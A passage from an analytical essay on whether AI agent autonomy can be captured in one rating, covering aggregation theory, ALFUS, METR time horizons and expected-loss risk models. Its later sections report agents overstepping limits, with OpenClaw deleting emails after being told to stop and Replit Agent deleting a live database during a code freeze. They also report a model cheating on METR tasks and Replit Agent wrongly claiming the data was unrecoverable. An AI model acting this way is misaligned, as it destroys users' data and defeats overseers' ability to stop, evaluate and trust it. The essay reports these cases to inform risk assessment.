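where 1(d ≥ 0) equals 1 if d is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The three terms cover the cases in which both ratings, one of them or neither copies the general rating. Raising p to the fifth power and averaging over the 16 pairs of general ratings gives the chance that the first agent is at least as high on everything. Subtracting the chance of identical profiles and doubling gives the second column below.

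| Correlation r | One profile dominates | Identical profiles | Neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 0.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 2.4% | 39.8% |
| 0.8 | 74.4% | 11.1% | 14.5% |

These percentages depend on the model and on how coarse the ratings are, because ties make it easier for one agent to dominate another. If the measurements were fine enough never to tie and the five dimensions were independent, one agent would dominate the other in only 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of pairs. If such measurements followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between dimensions, the share would be one in three. Some of the apparent order among agents would therefore come from the coarseness of the ratings.

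A five-level scale also loses some of the order that dominance provides. Each level holds about 205 profiles on average. The longest chain in which every profile dominates the one before it has 16 profiles, because each step must add at least 1 to the total of the ratings, which runs from 0 to 15. With only five levels, at least four of those 16 profiles must share a level. So even if the scale never ranks a profile below one it dominates, an owner could raise an agent's ratings three times in a row without changing its level. Sixteen levels, one for each total, would prevent this, but the two middle levels would each hold 155 profiles, none of which dominates another on the same level.

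However, dominance is too strict to be the only test of whether one agent is more autonomous than another. Suppose one agent is rated 3 on every dimension except fallback responsibility, where it is rated 0, and another is rated 0 on every dimension except fallback responsibility, where it is rated 1. Neither dominates the other, but almost everyone would readily call the first more autonomous.

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) study how people use words such as "healthy" that depend on several dimensions. One possible rule ranks one thing above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that such words leave as many pairs unranked as this rule does. They lean towards the view that the comparisons are vague. On that view, of two people with different strengths, one is at least as healthy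 as the other, but the meaning of the word doesn't settle which. If "autonomous" works like that, critics can't infer that neither of two agents is more autonomous just because each scores higher on some dimension. This is little help to someone who has to assign reviewers, because they still have to choose between the possible rankings.

### Three rules for four agents

The four invented agents show how much the single number depends on the rule used to combine the ratings. Their ratings appear below in the order action scope, permissions, check-in interval, goal latitude and fallback responsibility.

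| Agent | Ratings | Sum | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | 2, 3, 3, 1, 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Web researcher | 1, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Payments agent | 1, 3, 1, 0, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Coding assistant | 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 3 |

Adding the ratings with equal weights gives the same total to the payments agent, which spends money without asking, and the coding assistant, which can't change a file without approval. The payments agent is two steps higher on permissions and one on fallback responsibility, while the coding assistant is two steps higher on action scope and one on goal latitude. Giving permissions slightly more weight puts the payments agent ahead, and giving action scope slightly more weight puts the coding assistant ahead.

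Using an agent's highest rating as its overall score is sensible because an agent that is extreme on just one dimension may be able to do harm. But here it gives all four agents the top score. The web researcher, which needs approval for everything except browsing and taking notes, gets the same score as an agent that can delete a company's servers.

A third rule ranks agents on one dimension and uses the others only to break ties. In the next table, the tie-breakers apply in the order listed above.

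| First priority | Resulting order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Action scope | Coding, operations, payments, web |
| Permissions | Operations, payments, coding, web |
| Check-in interval | Operations, web, coding, payments |
| Goal latitude | Web, coding, operations, payments |
| Fallback responsibility | Operations, web, payments, coding |

The operations agent's profile dominates the payments agent's, so all five orders must rank it higher. No other pair of agents is ranked the same way in all five. The coding assistant comes first if action scope has priority and last if fallback responsibility does.

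### Averages of ordinal ratings

A sum also lets a high rating on one dimension offset a low rating on another, even with better weights. Suppose two agents are rated from 1 to 4 on two dimensions. The first agent has ratings of 4 and 1, and the second has 2 and 2. The first has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.

An ordinal scale allows the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be relabeled 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. The first agent still has 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The second now has 3 and 3, which average 3, so it comes out ahead. The agents and the order of the categories are unchanged, so the original result depended on assuming equal steps between ratings.

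The test behind this example comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by how far you can change their numbers without losing information. On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, any distinct labels will do. Ordinal and interval scales allow fewer changes, and on a ratio scale, such as length, you can only change the unit, as from inches to feet. A statistic suits a type of scale if its result still holds after any change that the scale allows.

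On an ordinal scale, the average fails this test but the median passes, because the middle rating stays in the middle under any relabelling that preserves the order. The operations agent has a median rating of 3, the web researcher has 2, and the other two agents each have 1.

Using the median across dimensions still assumes that a 2 for permissions is equivalent to a 2 for goal latitude. The median can also hide large differences between agents. An agent rated 1 on everything has the same median as an agent rated 3 for action scope and permissions and 1 on everything else, although the second could do far more damage.

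Stevens granted averages of ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, and noted that the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. Some later critics find his classification itself too rigid. Philippi (2021), in *On measurement scales*, argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse once one considers researchers' beliefs about what they measure.

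That criticism helps people who want to add up autonomy ratings. Raters may not know the exact size of each step, but they often know that one step isn't twenty times as big as another. They can then check whether a result holds for every spacing they find plausible. The operations agent rates higher than the web researcher by one step on action scope, two on permissions and one on fallback responsibility, and lower by one on goal latitude. It stays ahead unless that one step counts for more than the other four combined. But the payments agent and the coding assistant stop being tied if the top step on the permissions scale alone is made larger.

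### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A cleverer rule might seem able to combine the dimensions without relying on the size of the steps. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under certain conditions, no rule can. He was thinking of people who each rank the same options, but dimensions that each rank the same agents raise the same mathematical problem. D'Ambrosio and Hedden restate the theorem for dimensions. Suppose there are at least three agents and a finite number of dimensions. Then no rule for producing an overall ranking meets all of these conditions:

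- The rule uses only the order of the agents on each dimension. Relabelling the ratings in any order-preserving way, even a different way for each dimension, leaves the overall ranking unchanged.
- The overall ranking is complete and consistent.
- The rule works for every logically possible assignment of ratings to agents.
- An agent that is strictly higher on every dimension ranks strictly higher overall.
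- The overall order of two agents depends only on the ratings of those two.
- No dimension is a dictator, meaning a dimension on which a higher rating always brings a higher overall rank.

Every familiar rule breaks at least one condition. The sum and the highest rating both break the first, and a priority order makes its first dimension a dictator. Dominance is incomplete because it can leave two agents unranked. Scoring each agent by how many of a company's other agents it beats on each dimension breaks the fifth condition, because changing one agent's settings could reverse the order of two others.

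Majority rule, which ranks one agent above another if it scores higher on more dimensions, can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents differ only on action scope, permissions and check-in interval. Agent A scores 3, 2 and 1 on these dimensions, agent B scores 2, 1 and 3, and agent C scores 1, 3 and 2. A ranks above B on the first two dimensions, B ranks above C on the first and third, and C ranks above A on the last two.

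If a company is willing to leave some pairs of agents unranked, dominance may be its only option. Dominance ranks one agent above another only when it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a 1984 proof by John Weymark that no other rule can rank an agent higher whenever it dominates, avoid circular rankings, work for all possible ratings, use only the order on each dimension, compare two agents by their own ratings alone and treat all dimensions alike. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to the last condition. Fairness may require treating voters alike, but dimensions are not owed fairness, and some may matter more than others.

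Arrow's theorem rules out deriving a single scale of autonomy from the separate rankings alone, but it doesn't show that a single scale is impossible. One of several ways around the theorem is to deny that every combination of ratings occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three voters, two of whom always share a ranking, so that majority rule never produces a cycle. Dimensions that reliably rose together would have a similar effect.

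The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related objection to applying the theorem to moral values. She argued that voters can change their minds, but a moral value allows only one ranking of the same options, so a rule doesn't need to handle every possible ranking. This objection is less convincing for AI agents, because an owner can change an agent's permissions in a minute and the rule has to work with whatever ratings result.

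Another way around the theorem is to use grades, such as "good" and "poor", that mean the same thing to every voter. Ranking candidates by their median grade then satisfies the theorem's conditions, once they are restated for grades. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a closely related theorem applies if voters may have very different standards for each grade. The five dimensions of autonomy are closer to that case, because nobody has shown that a check-in every working day is the same grade of autonomy as permission for most actions with listed exceptions.

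These two dimensions suit different types of scale. Time between check-ins has a true zero, so it can use a ratio scale, on which eight hours is twice four. Goal latitude can only be ranked. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya for such mixtures of scales. It applies to at least three items whose dimensions fall into two or more groups, where each group uses ordinal, interval or ratio scales and ratings are not comparable across groups.

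Under Khmelnitskaya's assumptions, one group of dimensions determines the overall ranking, and the others don't even break ties. Khmelnitskaya assumes that the ranking is complete and consistent, covers every possible set of ratings, and compares two items only by their own ratings. Items with equal ratings on every dimension tie, and an item rated higher on every dimension ranks higher. Khmelnitskaya also assumes that tiny changes in the ratings can't change the order of two items that aren't tied, and that changes a group's scale allows, such as a new unit, can't affect the ranking.

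Hedden and Nebel reject the last assumption because the mathematics behind it doesn't distinguish a change in the world from a change of units. If every recorded length doubles, the objects may be twice as long, or the unit may have changed from inches to half-inches. Similarly, recorded check-in times can grow sixtyfold because the agents really run sixty times as long, which may well change their ranking, or because a company switched from hours to minutes, which shouldn't. Hedden and Nebel think rejecting the assumption removes the threat to overall comparisons in general, but they don't offer a rule for making them.

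A committee could therefore sort all 1,024 profiles into five levels by judgement without contradicting any theorem. It would have to decide how to weigh permission against goal latitude, and defend those decisions to people who disagree.

### Multiplying ratings in failure analysis

Engineers have long used a score that combines ordinal ratings without making those decisions openly. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product could fail and decides which to fix first. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) describes the car industry's version. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability of occurrence and how likely later tests are to miss it. It then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

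Multiplying ratings requires stronger assumptions than adding them, because the order of the products can depend on where each scale starts as well as on the size of its steps. Suppose a failure that could kill the driver is rated 10, 2 and 3, for a score of 60. A moderate failure rated 4, 4 and 4 scores 64, so the team fixes it first. If the scales had run from 2 to 11 instead of from 1 to 10, with steps of the same size, the two failures would have scored 132 and 125, and the dangerous one would have come first.

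The number is also ambiguous, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. A failure with ratings of 3, 5 and 4 also scores 60, although it is far less severe than the failure that could kill the driver. Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, calls this ambiguity a major limitation, and *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* describes the method as "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

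In 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the number with Action Priority tables. A team looks up its combination of ratings in a table and finds a high, medium or low priority for action. The tables give most weight to severity, whereas the product treated all three ratings the same. The old number is still in use. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, describes both methods and advises teams to deal with every high-severity failure before using either. It also warns managers against requiring action above a fixed score, because this "can easily become a numbers game". A team can avoid extra work by lowering one rating until the product falls below that score.

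The handbook abandoned the arithmetic, but its replacement is still a single ordinal scale, with three levels. A table doesn't make it any easier to weigh severity against detection, but it records each result in a particular row that an engineer can object to. Someone designing a scale of agent autonomy could also use a table, although five dimensions with four ratings each would require 1,024 rows or a set of rules to generate them.

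### When the loss changes a decision

Every summary leaves out information, which is why people use summaries. A film's age rating omits nearly everything about the film, but it is enough for a cinema to decide whom to admit. Similarly, an autonomy level loses nothing that matters for a decision if every agent at that level should get the same decision.

For any one yes-or-no decision, two levels are enough. If a company only has to decide which agents need a person on call overnight, it can sort all 1,024 profiles into those that do and those that don't. It doesn't matter for this decision that each group contains hundreds of profiles, or that in most pairs within a group neither profile dominates the other.

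A single scale becomes a problem when it has to guide several decisions. Suppose the company must also decide which agents to confine to a sandbox and which to give a spending limit. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight possible combinations of answers, more than five levels can distinguish. The coding assistant may need the sandbox but not the spending limit, and the payments agent the reverse. Both have a sum of 6, so a company that chose controls by the sum would have to give them the same ones.

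If only five of the eight combinations occur among the company's agents, five levels would be enough, one for each package of controls. But these levels might not form an order, because a package with a sandbox and no spending limit is neither stricter nor looser than one with a spending limit and no sandbox. The numbers would then identify the packages without ranking them.

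## Have computed autonomy scores solved the problem?

Some engineers have tried to calculate autonomy from measurements, because a committee that sorts agents into levels by judgement has to defend every choice. One of the most thorough attempts is Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which a working group led by the US standards institute NIST began in 2003. The group's members came from the armed forces, other government bodies and defence companies. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes what they had produced after 17 workshops.

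### How ALFUS builds a score

ALFUS scores an uncrewed vehicle on three axes. Mission complexity includes how many subtasks the mission has and how much the vehicle must plan as it goes. Environmental complexity covers terrain, obstacles, weather and radio interference. Human independence covers what share of the mission people spend intervening, how much of the plan they wrote beforehand, and how heavy their workload is.

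An evaluator breaks the mission into small tasks, scores each task on every relevant metric, and averages the scores upward until the mission has one score per axis. The evaluator can then average the three axis scores into a single number, but the group's consensus was that this number was oversimplified.

Some of the metrics were unfinished. One divides the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. But the ratio is also 1 on a railway and in a tunnel through rubble, although the two differ greatly in difficulty, so the group proposed rating difficulty separately.

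The averages also need weights, because some metrics matter more to a mission than others. Huang and colleagues tell evaluators to use only 0 and 1 until the group agrees on guidelines, so a metric either counts fully or not at all. Yet their illustration of a scoring tool uses a weight of 1.2. It combines scores of 6 and 8 as

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

A weighted average would normally divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which gives about 7.1. Dividing by the number of metrics can produce a result above the top of the scale, since two scores of 10 would give 11. The group hadn't decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

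In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of slides about the project, Huang compares averaging the scores with taking the lowest one. Suppose a vehicle scores 9 on three metrics and 1 on how quickly it responds. Its average is 7, but Huang warns that such a level 7 may not be what the user wanted. The lowest score, 1, is a safer guide, but Huang expects this rule to be too strict and to make vehicles expensive to develop.

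The axes overlap as well. A wall in a vehicle's path is part of the environment, but it also makes the mission harder, so a total may count it twice. The group considered merging these two axes but kept them separate. It couldn't settle whether a mission's complexity depends on how much people help with it.

Huang and colleagues give three sets of scores for mission, environment and independence that each add up to 15: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). None of these sets dominates another, and the group left open whether the shared total means anything useful.

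One of the group's trial schemes gives each axis 0 to 3 points and adds them up. A vehicle that a person operates by remote control gets 0 points for human independence. If it gets 3 for its mission and 3 for its environment, it totals 6, the same as a vehicle with 2 points on every axis.

### Human independence becomes the measure

At its first workshop, the group defined a vehicle's level of autonomy by all three axes. By the 2007 version, it used "level of autonomy" for human independence alone. It called the three axes together "contextual autonomous capability", with the mission and the environment as context for the level.

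The group had a good reason to want context. A washing machine runs without human help during a wash, but Huang and colleagues didn't think this alone should give it a high autonomy level. Under the revised definition, it apparently does have a high level, but in a very simple context. They accept a similar result for an ant, which might have the same level as a fully autonomous vehicle.

The change is an admission that how hard a job a machine can do and how little help it gets are different properties, and that their sum measures neither. Feng and colleagues later separated autonomy from capability for similar reasons. The change is also an admission that a level means little without a description of the job.

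Even so, human independence has several parts. If people plan a whole drone flight in advance and then leave the drone alone, the flight scores high for lack of intervention and low for planning. Combining those scores into one level again requires weights.

### Charts and formulas for robots

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who also contributed to ALFUS, had addressed the problem for drones with a chart in his 2002 paper *Metrics, Schmetrics!* The chart has eleven levels, from remotely operated to fully autonomous, according to Gyagenda and Roth's *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023). Its criteria cover perception, analysis, decision making and capability. A chart avoids the arithmetic, but its users still need a rule for rating a drone that perceives its surroundings at one level and makes decisions at another.

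Clothier, Williams and Perez tested ten frameworks, including Clough's chart and ALFUS, on six drones. Gyagenda and Roth report that only four could classify all six drones, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that framework did not distinguish between a drone that could work unsupervised, one that needed supervision and one that a person flew remotely. Six drones is a small sample, but any scale of autonomy ought to detect these differences.

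Other scores measure how much people are involved. A measure from 1991 rated a robot as more autonomous the fewer commands it received and the less data it sent back for interpretation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses the disengagement rate, which reflects how often a self-driving car has to give up control during testing. Gyagenda and Roth object that the 1991 measure treats all commands as equally important, and that a company can improve its disengagement rate by testing on easy routes.

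Their own score is for robots that work without supervision. For each capability that a task requires, such as steering, they divide the largest error variance the task allows by the robot's actual variance, and the longest response time it allows by the actual time. Call these ratios P, for precision, and T, for time. A robot that only just meets both requirements has a P and a T of 1. With n capabilities, its degree of autonomy is

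DoA = n² / Σ [1 / (Pᵢ × Tᵢ)].

Suppose a robot needs only steering and braking. Its braking has exactly the permitted variance and response time, so P × T is 1. Its steering has half the permitted amount of each, so P × T is 4. The degree of autonomy is 4 / (1 + 1/4) = 3.2. Adding the two products would give 5, so the formula limits how far excellent steering can make up for mediocre braking.

Variances and times are on ratio scales, so the objection to averaging ordinal ratings doesn't apply to this score. However, Gyagenda and Roth also give each robot an ordinal level, and the level and the score can rank robots differently. They compare two hypothetical cars. The first meets the requirements everywhere and gets the top level, 4. The second isn't precise enough for towns and gets level 2, but on motorways its degree of autonomy is 27.5, compared with 23.5 for the first.

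Both degrees describe how well a car drives. The level accounts for supervision only by placing every robot that a person controls or supervises at 0, however much of the work the person does.

### The hardest tasks an agent can finish

For AI agents, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the highest task complexity at which an agent still reaches a chosen success rate. They collected records of agents working on benchmark tasks and divided each record into purposeful steps, so that a string of mouse clicks might become "switch between colour themes". A task's complexity k is the number of its smallest steps. If SR(k) is the success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the required rate, then

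autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}.

The choice of H can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 90% of two-step tasks and 70% of three-step tasks, while another succeeds on 85%, 84% and 82%. If H is 80%, the second agent ranks higher, with a score of 3 to the first agent's 2. If H is 90%, the first agent still scores 2, but the second doesn't reach 1.

Wang and colleagues found that success in software engineering, one of the agents' best domains, dropped sharply as tasks became more complex. Agents had more autonomy in design tasks and did better at self-contained work than at finding information or coordinating with others. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about higher levels there.

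Counting steps is a rough measure of complexity because it leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the environment changes. As a check, the researchers had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels. It rated the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

The measure can help a user decide what to delegate. If an agent misses an 80% target on a whole learning algorithm, the user can give it one part of the algorithm instead. But the calculation excludes permissions and supervision, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the result as a capability boundary.

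### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records their times, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

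GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have since become much longer and harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June 2026, METR couldn't reliably estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

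METR updated its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

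Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single model's horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

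A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, and METR explicitly rejects that reading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three. An agent can also run for a long time on short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same reasoning would apply to a payments agent that spends a month on invoices.

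How long an agent works alone depends largely on its owner. In early 2026, most Claude Code turns ended within a minute, although the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

### Scoring an agent's code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and his co-authors score an agent's orchestration code on impact and oversight. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications.

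Oversight is much closer to autonomy than a success rate is, because a developer can change oversight without making the model better or worse. Impact is closer to action scope. Adding oversight and impact would repeat the problem with the ALFUS totals.

### Which scores measure autonomy?

One way to separate autonomy from capability is to imagine that an agent's owner adds an approval step before every action and changes nothing else. A measure of the agent's autonomy should fall, while a measure of its capability should stay the same.

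| Score | Effect of adding an approval step | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| ALFUS, all three axes | Falls, but a harder mission can offset this | A mixture of autonomy and capability |
| ALFUS, human independence | Falls | Autonomy |
| Clough's chart | Probably falls, because decision making is one criterion | A mixture |
| Gyagenda and Roth's degree of autonomy | None, if the robot's own precision and speed are unchanged | Capability |
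| Wang and colleagues' complexity threshold | None | Capability |
| METR's time horizon | None | Capability |
| Code inspection | Should fall under oversight | Autonomy and action scope, separately |

The scores with the most exact arithmetic therefore mostly measure capability. Scores that vary with supervision still depend on ratings, and someone has to decide how to combine those ratings.

There is little evidence that different raters would give the same system the same score. The trial on six drones came closest to testing this, and most of the frameworks did badly in it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may judge an operator's workload differently. In Wang and colleagues' study, two people and a language model agreed about 90% of the time on which kinds of work a task involved, but they weren't rating autonomy.

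METR depends less on raters, because software can score its tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks, the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals. That is good evidence of consistency, although wide intervals make such agreement more likely.

Nobody seems to have checked whether any of these scores predicts accidents. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that risk rises with the gap between what a mission requires and what the vehicle can do. If they are right, a less independent vehicle on a mission beyond its abilities may be more dangerous than a very independent one on an easy mission. A company could test this on AI agents by recording how hard each task was, what the agent could reliably do and how closely anyone was watching, and then comparing the tasks that went wrong with those that didn't. It would have to keep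 the three records separate, because a combined score would hide the gap.

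## How can a single rating mislead a risk assessment?

An assessor who looks up an agent's autonomy level usually wants to know how much harm the agent could do. An accurate level can still mislead the assessor, because harm also depends on things the level doesn't measure, such as how often the agent makes mistakes and how serious each one is.

### The cost of mistakes between reviews

Two of the four invented agents are a web researcher that works overnight and a payments agent that a clerk reviews every hour. When the five ratings were added with equal weights, the researcher scored 9 and the payments agent scored 6. Suppose the researcher takes 500 actions a night and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake wastes $1 of computing. Suppose also that the payments agent makes 200 payments of $5,000 between reviews and gets 0.1% of them wrong.

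A simple model of the expected loss between reviews is

L = n × p × c,

where n is the number of actions, p is the chance that any one of them goes wrong, and c is the average cost of a mistake that nobody catches before the review. The researcher's expected loss is 500 × 0.02 × $1 = $10. The payments agent's is 200 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $1,000, or 100 times as much, although it makes mistakes less often and a person checks its work sooner.

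The model counts every wrong payment as a loss of the full $5,000, though a supplier might return the money. It also gives only the average loss. If the payments agent's mistakes are independent, there is about an 18% chance of at least one between reviews, usually costing $5,000. If they all come from one fault that affects every payment at once, there is a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but many companies would worry much more about the second.

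Autonomy affects n and c. A longer check-in interval raises n, and a wider action scope or set of permissions can raise c. The error rate p depends mainly on the agent's capability and the difficulty of its work, so a rating of autonomy alone leaves it out.

The three factors multiply, so the effect of changing one depends on the other two. Halving the time between reviews saves an expected $500 with the payments agent but only $5 with the researcher. If the payments agent could only draft payments for a clerk to check and send, c would fall almost to zero and the other factors would hardly matter. By contrast, one very low rating pulls an average only part of the way down.

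Averaging ratings can even reverse the order of risk. Suppose the company rates each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The researcher might get 3 for the number of actions, 3 for the error rate and 1 for cost, which average 2.3. The payments agent might get 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The ratings don't reflect that the costs differ by a factor of 5,000, while the error rates differ by a factor of 20 and the numbers of actions by only 2.5.

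Averaging would work if every step on every scale multiplied the underlying quantity by the same amount, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In base 10, the researcher's logarithms are about 2.7, −1.7 and 0, which add up to 1. The payments agent's are 2.3, −3 and 3.7, which add up to 3. The difference of 2 correctly represents a hundredfold difference in expected loss. But nobody has shown that ratings for permissions or goal latitude have steps of this kind.

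### Equal autonomy, unequal risk

Data on real agents show similar mismatches. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had its model Claude give each of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents two scores from 1 to 10, one for risk and one for autonomy. It then averaged the scores for clusters of similar actions.

| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a computer system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
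| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking features | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Looking up and displaying patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The first two clusters have the same autonomy score but very different risks. The agents that handled medical records had much less autonomy than those that sent reminders but took riskier actions.

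Anthropic chose most of these clusters because they were extreme, so they don't show how common such mismatches are. It also couldn't inspect the underlying data and suspects that many of the apparent attacks were tests. Across the whole sample, risk was mostly low while autonomy varied widely, so a high autonomy score usually didn't mean an action was risky.

Mitchell and colleagues could still be right that risk rises with autonomy when the task stays the same. An agent that shows medical records to anyone who asks is presumably riskier than one that checks with a nurse first. But when a company ranks agents that do different tasks, the task can affect risk more than autonomy does.

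### New credentials at the same level

An owner can also make an agent riskier without changing how anyone supervises it. Suppose the owner gives the hypothetical coding assistant the password to the customer database so it can investigate a bug. The assistant still asks before it changes anything, and the programmer still checks its work a few times an hour, so its level on the ladder of user roles stays the same. But it can now read every customer's address, and the data could leak through its open network access.

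Some risk scores would also fail to reflect a new tool because they limit how much tools can add to the score. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of AI agents, adds up weighted counts for an agent's tools but caps the total, so another tool can't raise the score of an agent already at the cap.

A dispute over an outage at Amazon also involved access settings. In December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected a single cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

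According to Gizmodo, Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction makes sense if autonomy means only how often an agent consults its user, but not if it also includes permissions. A company that used the narrower definition would have to look for problems like this outside its autonomy ratings.

### From a product to one installation

Feng and colleagues rate whole products, but customers can set up the same product very differently. One Claude Code user might approve each command before it runs, while another lets them all run without approval. A product's rating therefore describes, at best, its usual settings.

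An agent can behave differently even when its settings are identical. Summer Yue, whose post Willison (2026) reproduces, told the personal agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. This worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails and carried on after she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer. The agent's nominal autonomy level was the same in both inboxes, since it was supposed to get approval in each.

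If two customers run the same code but have different passwords or inbox sizes, the code inspection that *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes would probably miss the difference.

### Designing to stay below a threshold

Schemes such as TrustX's, which require stricter controls at higher levels, give developers a reason to aim for a lower level. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, an agent reaches the top level when the model writes and runs new code. A developer could remove that feature and instead supply 400 ready-made functions, including one that deletes a database. The agent would drop a level but could still do much of the same damage.

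A developer could add a single approval prompt to an agent that otherwise works alone. On the scale of user roles, this might change the user from an observer to an approver, even if nearly everyone clicks "yes".

Documented cases of developers gaming autonomy levels are hard to find, so this is more a plausible risk than an established practice. The closest precedent is a warning that engineering teams can game a fixed threshold for failure scores.

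### Three deleted databases

The owners of three databases that coding agents deleted in 2025 and 2026 published accounts detailed enough to estimate how an assessor would have rated each agent before the deletion.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit Agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes to the program, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered.

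SaaStr hadn't realised that the development and live versions shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this part of the story in a post that NDTV reproduces, writing that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

Feng and colleagues had placed Replit Agent at level 3 of 5, based on what was public a month earlier. The level was probably accurate, since Lemkin was directing the work throughout. But they gave GitHub's Copilot agent the same level, and that rating would not have led anyone to ask which database Replit Agent could reach, whereas inspecting its action scope would have. Replit responded by separating the two databases, and its current documentation describes a separate production database for each published app. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin later warned users to be completely sure what data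 an agent can touch.

The second deletion happened while the owner was watching. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, 2026). The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and lists them in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates.

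Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, while he copied the old files across so the agent could compare them. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which also listed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses. It then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because this would be simpler than deleting things one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded reasonable and let it continue. The command deleted the platform and two and a half years of students' work, which Amazon restored a day later.

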